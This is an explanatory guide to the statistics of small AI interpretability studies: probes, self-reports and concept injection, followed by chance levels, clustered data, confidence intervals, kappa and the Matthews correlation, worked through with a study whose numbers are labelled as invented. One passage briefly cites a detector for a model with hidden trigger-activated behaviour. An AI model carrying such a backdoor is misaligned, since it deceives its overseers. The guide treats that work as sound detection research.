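# How to read small classification studies of AI models' internal states: accuracy, confusion matrices, calibration and p-values

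## The studies and the statistics they rest on

Classification studies of internal states test whether an AI model holds a particular piece of information internally, or can report it, by comparing a series of guesses with known answers. The models are large language models, which turn a text into long lists of numbers, called activations, layer after layer before they produce the next word. "Internal state" is a loose name for anything the activations carry at a given moment, such as a topic, a degree of confidence or a lean towards one answer.

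Such a study produces a score, usually the percentage of guesses that were right, often from a few dozen cases. A score of 45% is worse than chance if there are two possible answers but well above chance if there are four. Even then, much of it may be due to luck or to the way the researchers arrived at their set-up. The statistics used to distinguish these possibilities are mostly elementary, but they are hard to apply to data that a language model generated.

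### Probes and self-reports

The older kind of study uses a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the general method. A model *f* processes an input *x* and produces activations *f_l(x)* at layer *l*. The probe *g* maps *f_l(x)* to some property *z*. For instance, to find out whether a model represents the truth or falsehood of a sentence, a researcher runs true and false sentences through it, stores the activations at one layer, trains *g* on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. A common choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold.

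High accuracy means that the label is decodable, so an outsider can recover it from the activations. This is evidence that the model represents a state, but only indirect evidence about anything else, including whether the model uses the information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that activations can carry leftovers of earlier processing that no later step uses. A flexible enough probe can also succeed by exploiting noise, so probe studies need their own controls.

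In a self-report test, researchers instead ask the model itself and score its answer, which it gives in words or chooses from a list. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, examine two designs. In one, researchers compute a label from the model's activations and ask the model to predict it. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) did this with short descriptions of everyday actions, some of them unethical. They projected the activations for each description onto one direction, taken either from a probe or from the main axes of variation in the data, and sorted the results into two bins. The model then saw a series of descriptions with their bin labels and had to label a new one. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) gave the model 30 labelled examples and used three bins, representing the balance between a fact the model had learned in training and a contradicting statement in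 the prompt. In the other design, researchers alter the activations and ask the model whether it detects a change.

A model can describe itself correctly without inspecting its internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that says it is a transformer-based language model because training taught it to. A model can also represent a state without being able to report it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tampered with the activations of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. When asked whether this had happened, the model was still most likely to answer "no", but a readout from some of its inner layers showed a clear trace of the tampering. Studies of self-reports and studies of internal representations therefore can't replace each other. Barez and colleagues recommend both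 mainly as sources of hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the model.

### Concept injection

Concept injection is one such intervention. Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it was about to respond to "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "ocean", and subtracted the average activations for other words. The result is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the concept. Lindsey then multiplied this vector by a chosen strength and added it to the activations at one layer while the model answered a prompt. The prompt explained that someone might have injected a thought and asked whether the model detected one. This method is useful because the experimenter injected the concept and so knows the right answer, which is rarely the case for questions about internal states.

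Other trials use the same prompt with no injection. Without these control trials, a model that claimed to detect something every time would look perfect. Researchers therefore report both the hit rate (the share of injected trials on which the model claims a detection) and the false-positive rate (the same share for control trials). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports results for a version of the model Gemma3-27B that had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. This version claimed a detection on about 40% of injected trials, but its false-positive rate was 42.3%, so the hit rate was not evidence that it could detect injections.

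Detecting an injection and naming the concept are different tasks, and studies score them differently. Lindsey had a second language model grade each free-form answer, which counted as a success only if it was coherent, affirmed that there was an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also measures naming alone: the researchers start the model's reply with a statement that it detects a thought, so the model only has to name the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues restricted the answers further, to a fixed list. They injected one of nine concepts during the first turn of a conversation, removed the vector, and then asked the model to pick the concept's number from the list. They ran each trial five times with the list in a different order, to rule out position effects, and read the probability of each number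 directly from the model instead of sampling answers.

Samples in these experiments tend to be small for practical reasons. Researchers write the prompts by hand and may have only a couple of wordings. Each concept needs its own vector and, ideally, a check that the vector does what it should. Every free-form answer needs grading, and someone should check the grader. Many of the experiments are also exploratory. Lindsey used a list of 50 randomly selected words and ran two variants of the prompt for 50 trials each. Larger samples are possible. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, for example, used 500 concepts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe reading probabilities directly as several orders of magnitude more efficient than estimating small shifts by sampling, but this requires access to the model's internals, which most outsiders do not have for commercial models.

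### The statistical vocabulary

A trial is one presentation of the question with one scored answer. For a probe, a trial is one text with its stored activations and one predicted label. A class is one of the possible labels, so a yes-or-no question has two classes and a choice among four concepts has four.

Sampling variation is the difference between a study's score and the average score it would get over endless repeats. To predict its size, ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* treats each answer as an independent draw with a fixed probability *p* of being right. The number of right answers in *N* trials then has a variance of *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. A model that guesses among four options in 40 trials will get 10 right on average, with a variance of 7.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.7. Roughly four in five such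 studies will produce between 7 and 13 right answers, and one in ten will produce 14 or more, which is at least 35% accuracy from guessing alone.

People sometimes mistake chance variation for a finding. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues gave language models 50 versions of the same hundred school maths problems, each with different numbers, and highlighted how much the scores varied between versions. One Llama model's scores ranged from about 69% to 81%. An analysis in ICLR Blogposts found that this range was well inside what independent draws alone would produce.

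The null hypothesis is the uninteresting explanation that a study is designed to rule out. It has to be specific enough to calculate probabilities from, such as "each answer matches the injected concept with probability one quarter, whatever the concept" rather than "the model cannot introspect".

The p-value measures how incompatible the data are with that account. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which sets out the American Statistical Association's position, defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result equal to or more extreme than the one observed. Etz quotes and explains this definition in *What does the ASA statement on p-values mean for psychology?* Suppose an AI model chooses among four concepts on each of four trials and gets three right. A guesser would get exactly three right with probability 12/256 and all four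 with probability 1/256, so the p-value is 13/256, or about 0.05.

A p-value of 0.05 does not mean that there is a 5% chance that the model was guessing. The Association's principles, listed in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016), rule out this reading. Suppose that 90 out of 100 models guess and the other 10 recognise the concept every time. All 10 that recognise it will get at least three right, and so will four or five of the guessers. Nearly a third of the models that get at least three right are therefore guessers, even though getting exactly three right gives a p-value of 0.05. That fraction depends on how common guessers were to begin with, which a p-value does not take into account. A p-value also does not measure how large an effect is.

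A confidence interval is a range of values for the true score, calculated from the data by a method with a known success rate. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. People often misread the 95% as the probability that one particular interval contains the true score. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that this mistake and the one about p-values are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. In practice, the width of the interval matters most, because a wide interval means that very different true scores could easily have produced the same data.

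A probe often gives a graded score rather than a yes-or-no answer, with higher scores when the activations look more like the positive class. Someone must then choose a threshold before accuracy can be calculated. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three injected trials score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two control trials score 0.5 and 0.1. The injected trial scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A score with no information gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average. An early example is a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a model with hidden behaviour that a trigger in the text sets off. According to Barez and colleagues, its AUROC was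 over 99%, so an input with the trigger almost always scored higher than one without it. AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a user would get at any particular threshold.

The last distinction is between confirmatory and exploratory analyses. The glossary of *Open and reproducible science practices in psychoneuroendocrinology* defines confirmatory analyses as those planned in advance to test specific hypotheses, and exploratory analyses as unplanned ones that serve to discover patterns. Trying prompts until one draws an interesting reply is exploratory, while running that prompt again on new concepts, with the scoring rule and the test fixed beforehand, is confirmatory. Both are respectable, but they need separate data. *Preregistration of exploratory research* calls it a logical fallacy to generate a hypothesis and test it on the same observations. The usual p-value calculation assumes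 a single analysis chosen before anyone saw the results. Readers can check that assumption if the study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers deposited their hypotheses and analysis plan in a time-stamped document before collecting or analysing the data.

### An invented study with four concepts

From here on, the running example is an invented study, with numbers made up to resemble the results of small experiments. On each trial, the researchers inject one of four concepts (ocean, justice, anger, music) into the model, which then has to pick the injected concept from a list of the four. They use two wordings of the question and sample each five times per concept, which gives 10 trials per concept and 40 in total. They repeat each prompt because a language model normally chooses its words at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can produce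 different answers.

| Injected concept | Answer: ocean | Answer: justice | Answer: anger | Answer: music | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Justice | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Anger | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Music | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| All | 20 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 40 |

The correct answers are on the diagonal of the confusion matrix. They total 7 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 18, which is an accuracy of 45%, compared with 25% for guessing.

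Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probe's performance of 87.8 is high or low, and what it should be compared with. The same questions apply to a score of 45%, or 18 of 40. Half of the model's answers were "ocean", including 13 of the 30 on trials where the researchers had injected something else, so some of its 7 correct answers out of 10 for ocean may reflect a habit of answering "ocean" rather than recognition. The 40 answers may also not amount to 40 independent observations. Four concepts and two wordings make only eight different set-ups, and if the five samples from each nearly always agree, the extra answers add little. Readers also need to know how often guessing would produce 18 correct answers, how much the score might change if someone repeated the study, and whether the researchers chose the layer, injection strength and two wordings beforehand or kept the combination that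 gave the best result.

A reader should also ask what the score measures. Every trial contained an injection and the model had to choose a concept, so the results can't give a false-positive rate or show that the model could tell an injected trial from an ordinary one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* notes that it is unsurprising for a model to output "bread" after researchers add a "bread" vector in a late layer. A similar push towards the injected word might have produced the 18 right answers without any report on an internal state.

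## Deciding what counts as one observation

The formula for sampling variation assumes independent draws, meaning that one right answer doesn't make the next more or less likely to be right. Data from language models often break this assumption, because many rows can come from one prompt, one response or one concept vector. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses Hurlbert's term "pseudoreplication" for the error of counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units.

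A cluster is a group of rows that resemble each other because they share a source. The tokens (words and word fragments) in one response form a cluster because neighbouring tokens have very similar activations. Repeated samples of one prompt also form a cluster, because they share whatever makes that prompt easy, hard or suggestive. So do rewordings of one item. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that many benchmarks draw their prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, whose members tend to get similar responses. Trials of one concept are related too, because if a study's vector for "justice" is poor, it worsens the results of every justice trial.

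The extreme case is temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at 0 the model always chooses the most probable one, so repeated runs of a prompt give almost identical outputs. Suppose the invented study ran at temperature 0 and the model got 20 of 40 answers right. If the 40 answers were independent, a guesser would do at least that well in fewer than one in a thousand studies. But if each group of five answers is one answer copied five times, the real result is 4 right out of 8, which a guesser would match or beat about 11% of the time.

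### The design effect

Most data fall somewhere between independent rows and exact copies, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) measures where. It is the variance between clusters divided by the total variance, so it is 0 if answers from the same cluster are no more alike than answers from different clusters, and 1 if all answers within each cluster are the same.

The design effect is the variance of the study's average divided by the variance it would have with the same number of independent observations. According to Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Kish introduced it in 1965 for surveys that sampled people within neighbourhoods. For clusters of equal size *m* it is

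1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC.

The formula follows from the variance of a sum. If *m* answers each have variance *v*, and each pair has a correlation equal to the ICC, their sum has variance *mv* + *m*(*m* − 1) × ICC × *v*. Dividing this by *mv*, the variance if the answers were independent, gives the design effect. The effective sample size is the number of rows divided by the design effect. The corrected standard error is the original standard error (the standard deviation of the score over repeated studies) multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

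The invented study has 40 trials in 8 groups of 5, one group for each combination of concept and wording. With an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 40 trials carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. The standard error of the 45% accuracy rises from 7.9 to 11.7 percentage points.

An ICC of 0.3 is a realistic guess for repeated answers to one prompt. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers a case where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6, so the ICC is one third. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, measured an ICC of 0.258 on 120 prompts with 20 answers each. This gives a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers are equivalent to about 407 independent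 ones. A study with eight groups can't measure its own ICC well, so it is better to try several values. In the example, an ICC of 0.1 leaves about 29 effective observations and an ICC of 0.5 leaves about 13.

The ICC can also be too high if researchers pool conditions that ought to differ. Suppose a model claims a detection on 90% of injected trials and 10% of control trials, and its answers to the same prompt are otherwise independent. The pooled "yes" answers have an ICC of 0.64, but only because the model is good at the task. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which covers models that judge the same item repeatedly, therefore computes the design effect separately for each true class.

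### Concepts and prompts as samples

The model draws five samples from one prompt independently of each other, so they are dependent only as evidence about other prompts. Whether clustering matters therefore depends on what the study claims. If it claims only that this model recognises these four concepts in these two wordings, every new sample adds information. Most studies make broader claims, so clustering matters for them.

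Miller treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and asks how the model would score on that population. The same reasoning applies to concepts. In the invented study, a claim about injected concepts in general rests on four concepts: ocean, justice, anger and music. More samples would improve the accuracy estimates for these four but give no information about a fifth.

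Detection rates can differ a great deal between concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* divided its 500 concepts at a detection rate of 32%. The model detected the 242 concepts above that rate 66.1% of the time, and the 258 below it 8.8% of the time. That division alone implies an ICC of about 0.35 for trials with the same concept. With that ICC, 40 trials spread evenly over four concepts have an effective sample size of just under 10. Increasing the number of trials to 1,000 per concept raises it only to about 11, because the effective size cannot exceed the number of concepts divided by the ICC.

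The choice of concepts can greatly affect measured accuracy, as results on nine concepts from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues show. In the prompt setting where identification worked best, the model correctly identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but never "cats" or "bread". A study of four concepts would have averaged at least 68% if they included programming, death and truth, but at most 50% if they included cats and bread.

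Treating concepts as a sample also assumes that the researchers drew them at random. Lindsey's list of 50 words was random, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues chose their nine concepts to span concrete objects, abstract notions and emotions. Choosing concepts for variety is sensible in a small study, but a standard error then can't account for concepts that the researchers would never have thought to choose.

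The unit also determines which rate a study can report. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives an example from the model card of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal, and for one of those prompts, only about half of the sampled responses were judged more harmful. The card gives a rate per prompt, but readers can't use it to work out the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

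### How clusters leak labels to a probe

For a probe, clustering can inflate the accuracy itself as well as its apparent precision. One researcher showed this with R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, by recording its layer-10 activations at every token while it answered 50 multiple-choice questions, which produced more than 10,000 rows. The researcher then trained a simple classifier to identify which of the 50 responses a token came from. The test was five-fold cross-validation, which divides the rows at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Chance was about 2%, and the classifier was right more than 90% of the time. The researcher was wary of such a high figure and tried a random forest, a different kind of classifier, which still reached 65%.

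Now suppose the goal is to test whether the activations show that the model is heading for a wrong answer. Every token in a response gets the same label, right or wrong. Random folds put some tokens of each response in the training data and their neighbours in the test data, so a classifier can recognise the response and reuse its label. This would work even if coin tosses had decided the label of each of the 50 responses. A classifier that recognised the response 90% of the time, and guessed otherwise, would score 95% without learning anything about errors.

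The remedy is a grouped split, which keeps all rows from a cluster on the same side of the division between training and test data. Anglin recommends splitting at the highest level of the hierarchy, unless the classifier will never have to deal with new members of that level. A probe that is supposed to work on new concepts should therefore face test concepts that were absent from training, even if the individual prompts were all different. (Cross-validation has other faults, which matter most for probes trained on few examples.)

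Grouped splits usually lower the score and leave fewer distinct cases for training. The probe can still learn the quirks of its training responses, so adding more tokens from the same responses can make the probe worse. The test rows also remain dependent on each other. If the test set holds 10 responses with 200 tokens each, the accuracy still comes from 10 clusters.

### Three ways to analyse clustered data

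The simplest approach is to reduce each cluster to one value, such as the average score for a prompt or the activations at one token per response, and analyse those values as ordinary observations. This needs no special software and is easy for readers to check, but it leaves a small sample and discards any pattern within clusters. Averaging still uses the repeated answers, but each extra answer helps less. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the overall score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

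Setting the temperature to 0 is no substitute for averaging. In the same example, it removes the random variation within each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, because a question the model used to get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right.

Clustered standard errors keep all the rows and correct the uncertainty instead. Miller's formula is

SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s_i* − *s̄*)(*s_j* − *s̄*),

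where SE is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of answers, *s_i* and *s_j* are the scores of two different answers from the same cluster, and *s̄* is the overall average. The sum covers every such pair, in both orders. If answers in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

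Suppose that the 18 right answers in the invented study fell like this, with five samples in each cell:

| Injected concept | Right answers, first wording | Right answers, second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean | 5 | 2 |
| Justice | 0 | 4 |
| Anger | 3 | 1 |
| Music | 1 | 2 |

The average cell has 2.25 right answers. A quick way to apply the formula is to subtract 2.25 from each cell's count, square the results, add them up (19.5), take the square root (4.4) and divide by the 40 trials. The standard error is then 11.0 points, compared with 7.9 if the answers were independent. The correction can be much larger on real tests. Miller compared two reading tests and found that clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, which has many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H.

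A mixed model is a regression that gives each cluster its own offset and assumes that the offsets come from one common distribution, usually a bell curve. It estimates the spread of that distribution along with the effects of interest. Mixed models can handle prompts, concepts and wordings at once, and they suit questions such as whether injection strength matters after allowing for differences between concepts. For example, *Who Gets Named* used a mixed model with an offset for each prompt to compare markets, query languages and models. Mixed models also require extra assumptions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that the usual mixed model has a single figure for the variance between clusters, which is only an average if some clusters are much more uniform inside than others. Miller's formula does not make this assumption.

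Clustering can also help if a study is designed well. In *Who Gets Named*, every model answered every prompt, so differences between prompts largely cancelled out in comparisons between models, and applying a design effect would have adjusted the uncertainty in the wrong direction. An injection study gets the same benefit if it uses each wording in both injected and control trials. If one wording appears only in injected trials and another only in control trials, the study can't separate the effect of injection from the effect of wording.

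### When there are too few clusters

Clustered standard errors and mixed models both require estimating from the data how much clusters vary, and four or eight clusters are too few for that. In the invented study, the clusters for a claim about concepts in general should be the four concepts, with 7, 4, 4 and 3 right answers. Miller's formula then gives a standard error of 7.5 points, smaller than the 7.9 for independent answers, even though the claim is broader. This is partly luck, because the two wordings for justice happened to fall on opposite sides of the study's average. It is also partly bias, because the formula measures deviations from that average, which was itself computed from the same four concepts. A mixed model has the same problem. The estimated ICC for concepts in these data is only 0.02, but four concepts are far too few to rule out a value like 0.35.

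*Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, describes the standard adjustments. They multiply the variance by *G*/(*G* − 1), where *G* is the number of clusters, and base the confidence interval on the *t* distribution with *G* − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives wider intervals when there are few clusters. For the four concepts, the standard error becomes 8.7 points and the interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way instead of the usual 1.96. It runs from 17% to 73%, which includes the 25% expected from guessing. Reducing each concept to one value and treating the four values as the sample gives exactly the same interval. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that even this adjustment is often too small when there are few clusters.

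Researchers disagree about how many clusters are enough. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. MacKinnon and colleagues reject any fixed minimum. They say 20 clusters can be enough if they are similar in size and behaviour, while 200 can be too few if one of them holds much of the data. They recommend checking the results with a bootstrap designed for clusters, which recomputes the test on many artificial datasets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) instead favours a Bayesian model of the clusters. A permutation test, which compares the real result with results from shuffled data, can also account for clusters if it shuffles them whole. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues correlated two scores across 24 prompts, built from four framings and six background documents,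 they shuffled entire framings and documents instead of treating the prompts as unrelated.

Ignoring the problem is worse than any of these imperfect corrections. Anglin simulated a classifier with a true score of 90% on texts from 5 to 50 people, with about 30 texts per person and an ICC of roughly 0.11. The 95% intervals computed as if the texts were independent contained the true score only about 65% of the time.

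The better solution is to collect more clusters, even if each has fewer rows. For a fixed 400 texts and an ICC of 0.1, Anglin calculates a margin of error of 4.3 points with 10 texts per person and 9.3 points with 50. By the same logic, 40 trials on 40 different concepts would support a general claim far better than 10 trials on each of four, although they would take more work to prepare. Researchers who can only manage four concepts can still report their accuracy on those four, as long as they name them and do not present it as the accuracy for concepts in general.

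## Setting the chance level and correcting accuracy for it

The invented study's 25% chance level comes from the common rule that chance is 1/*K* for *K* classes. The rule holds only in some designs, and using it in others can make a tendency to favor certain answers look like knowledge of an internal state.

### Which chance level to use

Suppose class *k* makes up a share *p_k* of the trials and a share *q_k* of the answers, and the answers have nothing to do with the classes. The expected accuracy, usually called the expected agreement, is then

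*p_e* = Σ *p_k* × *q_k*.

If every class has the same number of trials, each *p_k* is 1/*K*. The answer shares add up to 1, so the sum is 1/*K* however often the model gives each answer. In the invented study, the model said "ocean" on 50% of trials, "justice" and "anger" on 17.5% each and "music" on 15%. A quarter of each share adds up to 25%. Saying "ocean" more often raises the number of answers correct by chance on ocean trials and lowers it by the same amount on the others.

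The rule also holds when the classes are uneven and the guesses are evenly spread, but it fails when both are uneven. Suppose the researchers had injected ocean on 20 of the 40 trials, justice and anger on 7 each and music on 6, and the model's answers had the same shares as before. The expected agreement would be 33%, and a model that always answered "ocean" would score 50%.

Both figures are legitimate chance levels. The 33% is the accuracy expected from random guesses made with the model's own response frequencies, and the 50% is the majority-class baseline, the score for always naming the most common class. If the model scored 45%, its answers would contain some information about the injected concept, but someone who knew only that ocean was the most common injection could score higher by always answering "ocean".

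For self-reports, a chance level based on matched response frequencies is usually more appropriate, because the model has no information about how often each concept comes up. A trained probe should also have to beat the majority-class rate, since its training labels show which class is most common. Some self-report prompts also reveal class frequencies. The prompt in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) stated that half the trials would contain an injection, and the 30 labelled examples in Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' prompts would have revealed any imbalance among the three bins.

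Researchers can also measure chance by shuffling the labels. For self-reports, they randomly reassign the injected concepts to the trials and score the same answers again. The average score over many shuffles approaches the expected agreement. For a probe, they retrain it on the shuffled labels, so the baseline includes any accuracy that training can achieve without a real relationship between the activations and the labels. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, did this with a probe that predicted from a model's activations whether two countries share a border. Over ten shuffles, its average accuracy was between 49% and 52%, depending on the language model, compared with 81% to 87% on the real labels.

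Shuffling must keep each cluster whole, so that all tokens in a response still share a label. A probe that only recognises responses will then score about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, which reveals that tokens from the same response are in both the training and test sets. Shuffling token by token hides this leak because it lowers the baseline to about 50%.

### Balanced accuracy, kappa and their relatives

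Balanced accuracy is the average, over classes, of the share of each class labelled correctly:

balanced accuracy = (1/*K*) × Σ (right answers in class *k* / trials in class *k*).

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, calls balanced accuracy macro recall and proves that any guesser gets 1/*K* on average, whatever the class sizes. Someone who says "ocean" half the time regardless of the injection will be right on half of the ocean trials, and likewise for the other concepts, so each class score is the share of answers naming that concept. These shares add up to 1, so their average across the *K* classes is 1/*K*. In the invented study, the class scores are 70%, 40%, 40% and 30%, so the balanced accuracy is 45%, which equals the ordinary accuracy because the classes are the same size.

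With two classes, it is often easier to report the hit rate minus the false-positive rate, also known as Youden's *J* or informedness. This equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect classifier. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, explain it with students who copy some of the answers in a yes-or-no exam and guess the rest. If a student copies a share *c* of the answers and otherwise says yes with probability *g*, the hit rate is *c* + (1 − *c*)*g* and the false-positive rate is (1 − *c*)*g*. The difference is *c*, whatever the value of *g*. For the version of Gemma3-27B that claimed detections about as often without an injection as with one, the difference is about −2 points. Real models may apply a threshold to a graded signal instead of mixing knowledge and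 guesses, and another measure, d', is used for those cases.

Cohen's kappa starts from ordinary accuracy, *p_o*, and rescales it:

kappa = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*).

The numerator is how far accuracy exceeds expected agreement, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded it by. For the invented study, kappa is (0.45 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.27. With equal classes, kappa means the same as in the exam example. A model that recognised the concept on 27% of trials and guessed on the rest would be right 45% of the time. If 59% of those guesses were "ocean", it would also get about 7 of the 10 ocean trials right.

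The same rescaling works for other kinds of error. Liétard and colleagues also trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities and countries. They computed 1 minus the ratio of the real error to the error with shuffled labels, which is the formula for kappa if "error" means the share of wrong answers. The probes removed between 35% and 67% of the shuffled-label error, but their predictions were still off by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average. A corrected score measures only the improvement over chance, so a classifier can do much better than chance and still be of little use.

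The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the true classes and the answers, coded as zeros and ones. With two classes it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TP (true positives) counts the hits, FN the misses, FP the false positives and TN the correct "no" answers. The version for more classes has the same numerator as kappa, *p_o* − *p_e*, but divides by √[(1 − Σ *p_k*²)(1 − Σ *q_k*²)]. In the invented study it is 0.28, almost the same as kappa. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, prove that the two are equal whenever the confusion matrix is symmetric, so that each mistake is as common as its reverse. With two classes, that means equal numbers of misses and false positives.

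### What unequal classes do to the scores

Classes can become very unequal in injection studies, because researchers want to try many concepts, layers and strengths but see less need for controls. Lederman and Mahowald ran 61,575 injection trials and 30 control trials on a Qwen model. A model that always claimed a detection would be 99.95% accurate on these trials. They kept this imbalance from inflating their results by reporting hit rates and false-positive rates separately.

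The table gives the scores for two classifiers in studies of 100 trials. One always answers "no", and the other is right on 80% of the positives and 80% of the negatives.

| Classifier | Positives | Negatives | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Hit rate minus false-positive rate | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 10 | 90 | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 by convention |
| Right on 80% of each class | 50 | 50 | 80% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
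| Right on 80% of each class | 10 | 90 | 80% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

With 10 positives and 90 negatives, ordinary accuracy wrongly ranks a classifier that always says no (90%) above one that gets 8 of the positives and 72 of the negatives right (80%). Opitz uses a bookmaker who pays fair odds to explain how balanced accuracy avoids this. Each answer costs one coin, a right "yes" pays 10 coins and a right "no" pays 1.11. Always saying no costs 100 coins and wins back 100. The other classifier wins back 80 coins on the positives and 80 on the negatives, a profit of 60. It would make the same profit with 50 of each class if it got the same share of each right.

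Kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.35 even though the classifier has not changed. With 10 positives, it says yes 26 times (8 hits and 18 false positives), so the expected agreement is 0.1 × 0.26 + 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.692, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.692) / 0.308. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) gives a formula that makes the dependence on prevalence explicit:

kappa = 2π(1 − π) × *J* / [π(1 − γ) + (1 − π)γ],

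where π is the share of positives, γ is the share of "yes" answers and *J* is the hit rate minus the false-positive rate. As positives become rarer, the numerator shrinks towards zero, but the denominator does not, because the false positives keep γ up. If only 1% of the cases are positive, the same classifier has a kappa of 0.06.

If all trials belong to one class, kappa is zero however good the classifier is. *Automatic Detection of Microsleep Episodes With Deep Learning* calls this the main disadvantage of kappa, and it matters to anyone who wants to score each concept separately. The model in the invented study got 7 of the 10 ocean trials right, but kappa for those trials alone is (0.7 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 0.

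The verbal labels often attached to kappa are also unreliable because kappa depends on prevalence. *Predicting student outcomes using digital logs of learning behaviors* summarizes the usual labels, from Landis and Koch, as "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. On this scale, the classifier in the table is moderate with equal classes, fair with 10% positives and slight with 1%. The label also depends on the number of classes. An accuracy of 60% is slight with two equal classes (kappa 0.20) and moderate with four (0.47). Boundaries such as 0.20 and 0.40 don't follow from the definition of kappa, and the labels ignore sample size. The label "fair" is therefore less informative than the invented study's kappa of 0.27.

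### The dispute over kappa and the Matthews correlation

Delgado and Tibau want researchers to stop using kappa to compare classifiers, because it can rise as a classifier gets worse. One of their examples has one true positive, one false positive, one true negative and a growing number of false negatives. With 5 false negatives, accuracy is 25%, kappa is −0.20 and the Matthews correlation is −0.33. With 100, accuracy falls to 2% and the Matthews correlation falls to −0.49, but kappa rises to −0.02.

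This flaw is real but matters little for most studies of internal states. With two classes, extra errors can raise kappa only when it is already negative, as it is in the example. While it is positive, each extra miss lowers its numerator and raises its denominator, so kappa falls. With more than two classes, extra errors can raise a positive kappa if the classes are unequal in size, but not if the class sizes are equal and fixed, because kappa is then accuracy on another scale. Opitz also shows that extra errors can sometimes raise the Matthews correlation.

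Two pairs of judges can agree equally often and get different kappas, an older complaint that Delgado and Tibau trace through the medical literature. Suppose two models each face 60 injected and 40 control trials and each get 60 answers right. One claims a detection on 45 injected trials and 25 controls, and its kappa is 0.13. The other claims a detection on 25 injected trials and 5 controls, and its kappa is 0.26. The difference is reasonable here, though it may look unfair for judges, because the second model's hit rate exceeds its false-positive rate by 29 points and the first's by only 12.5.

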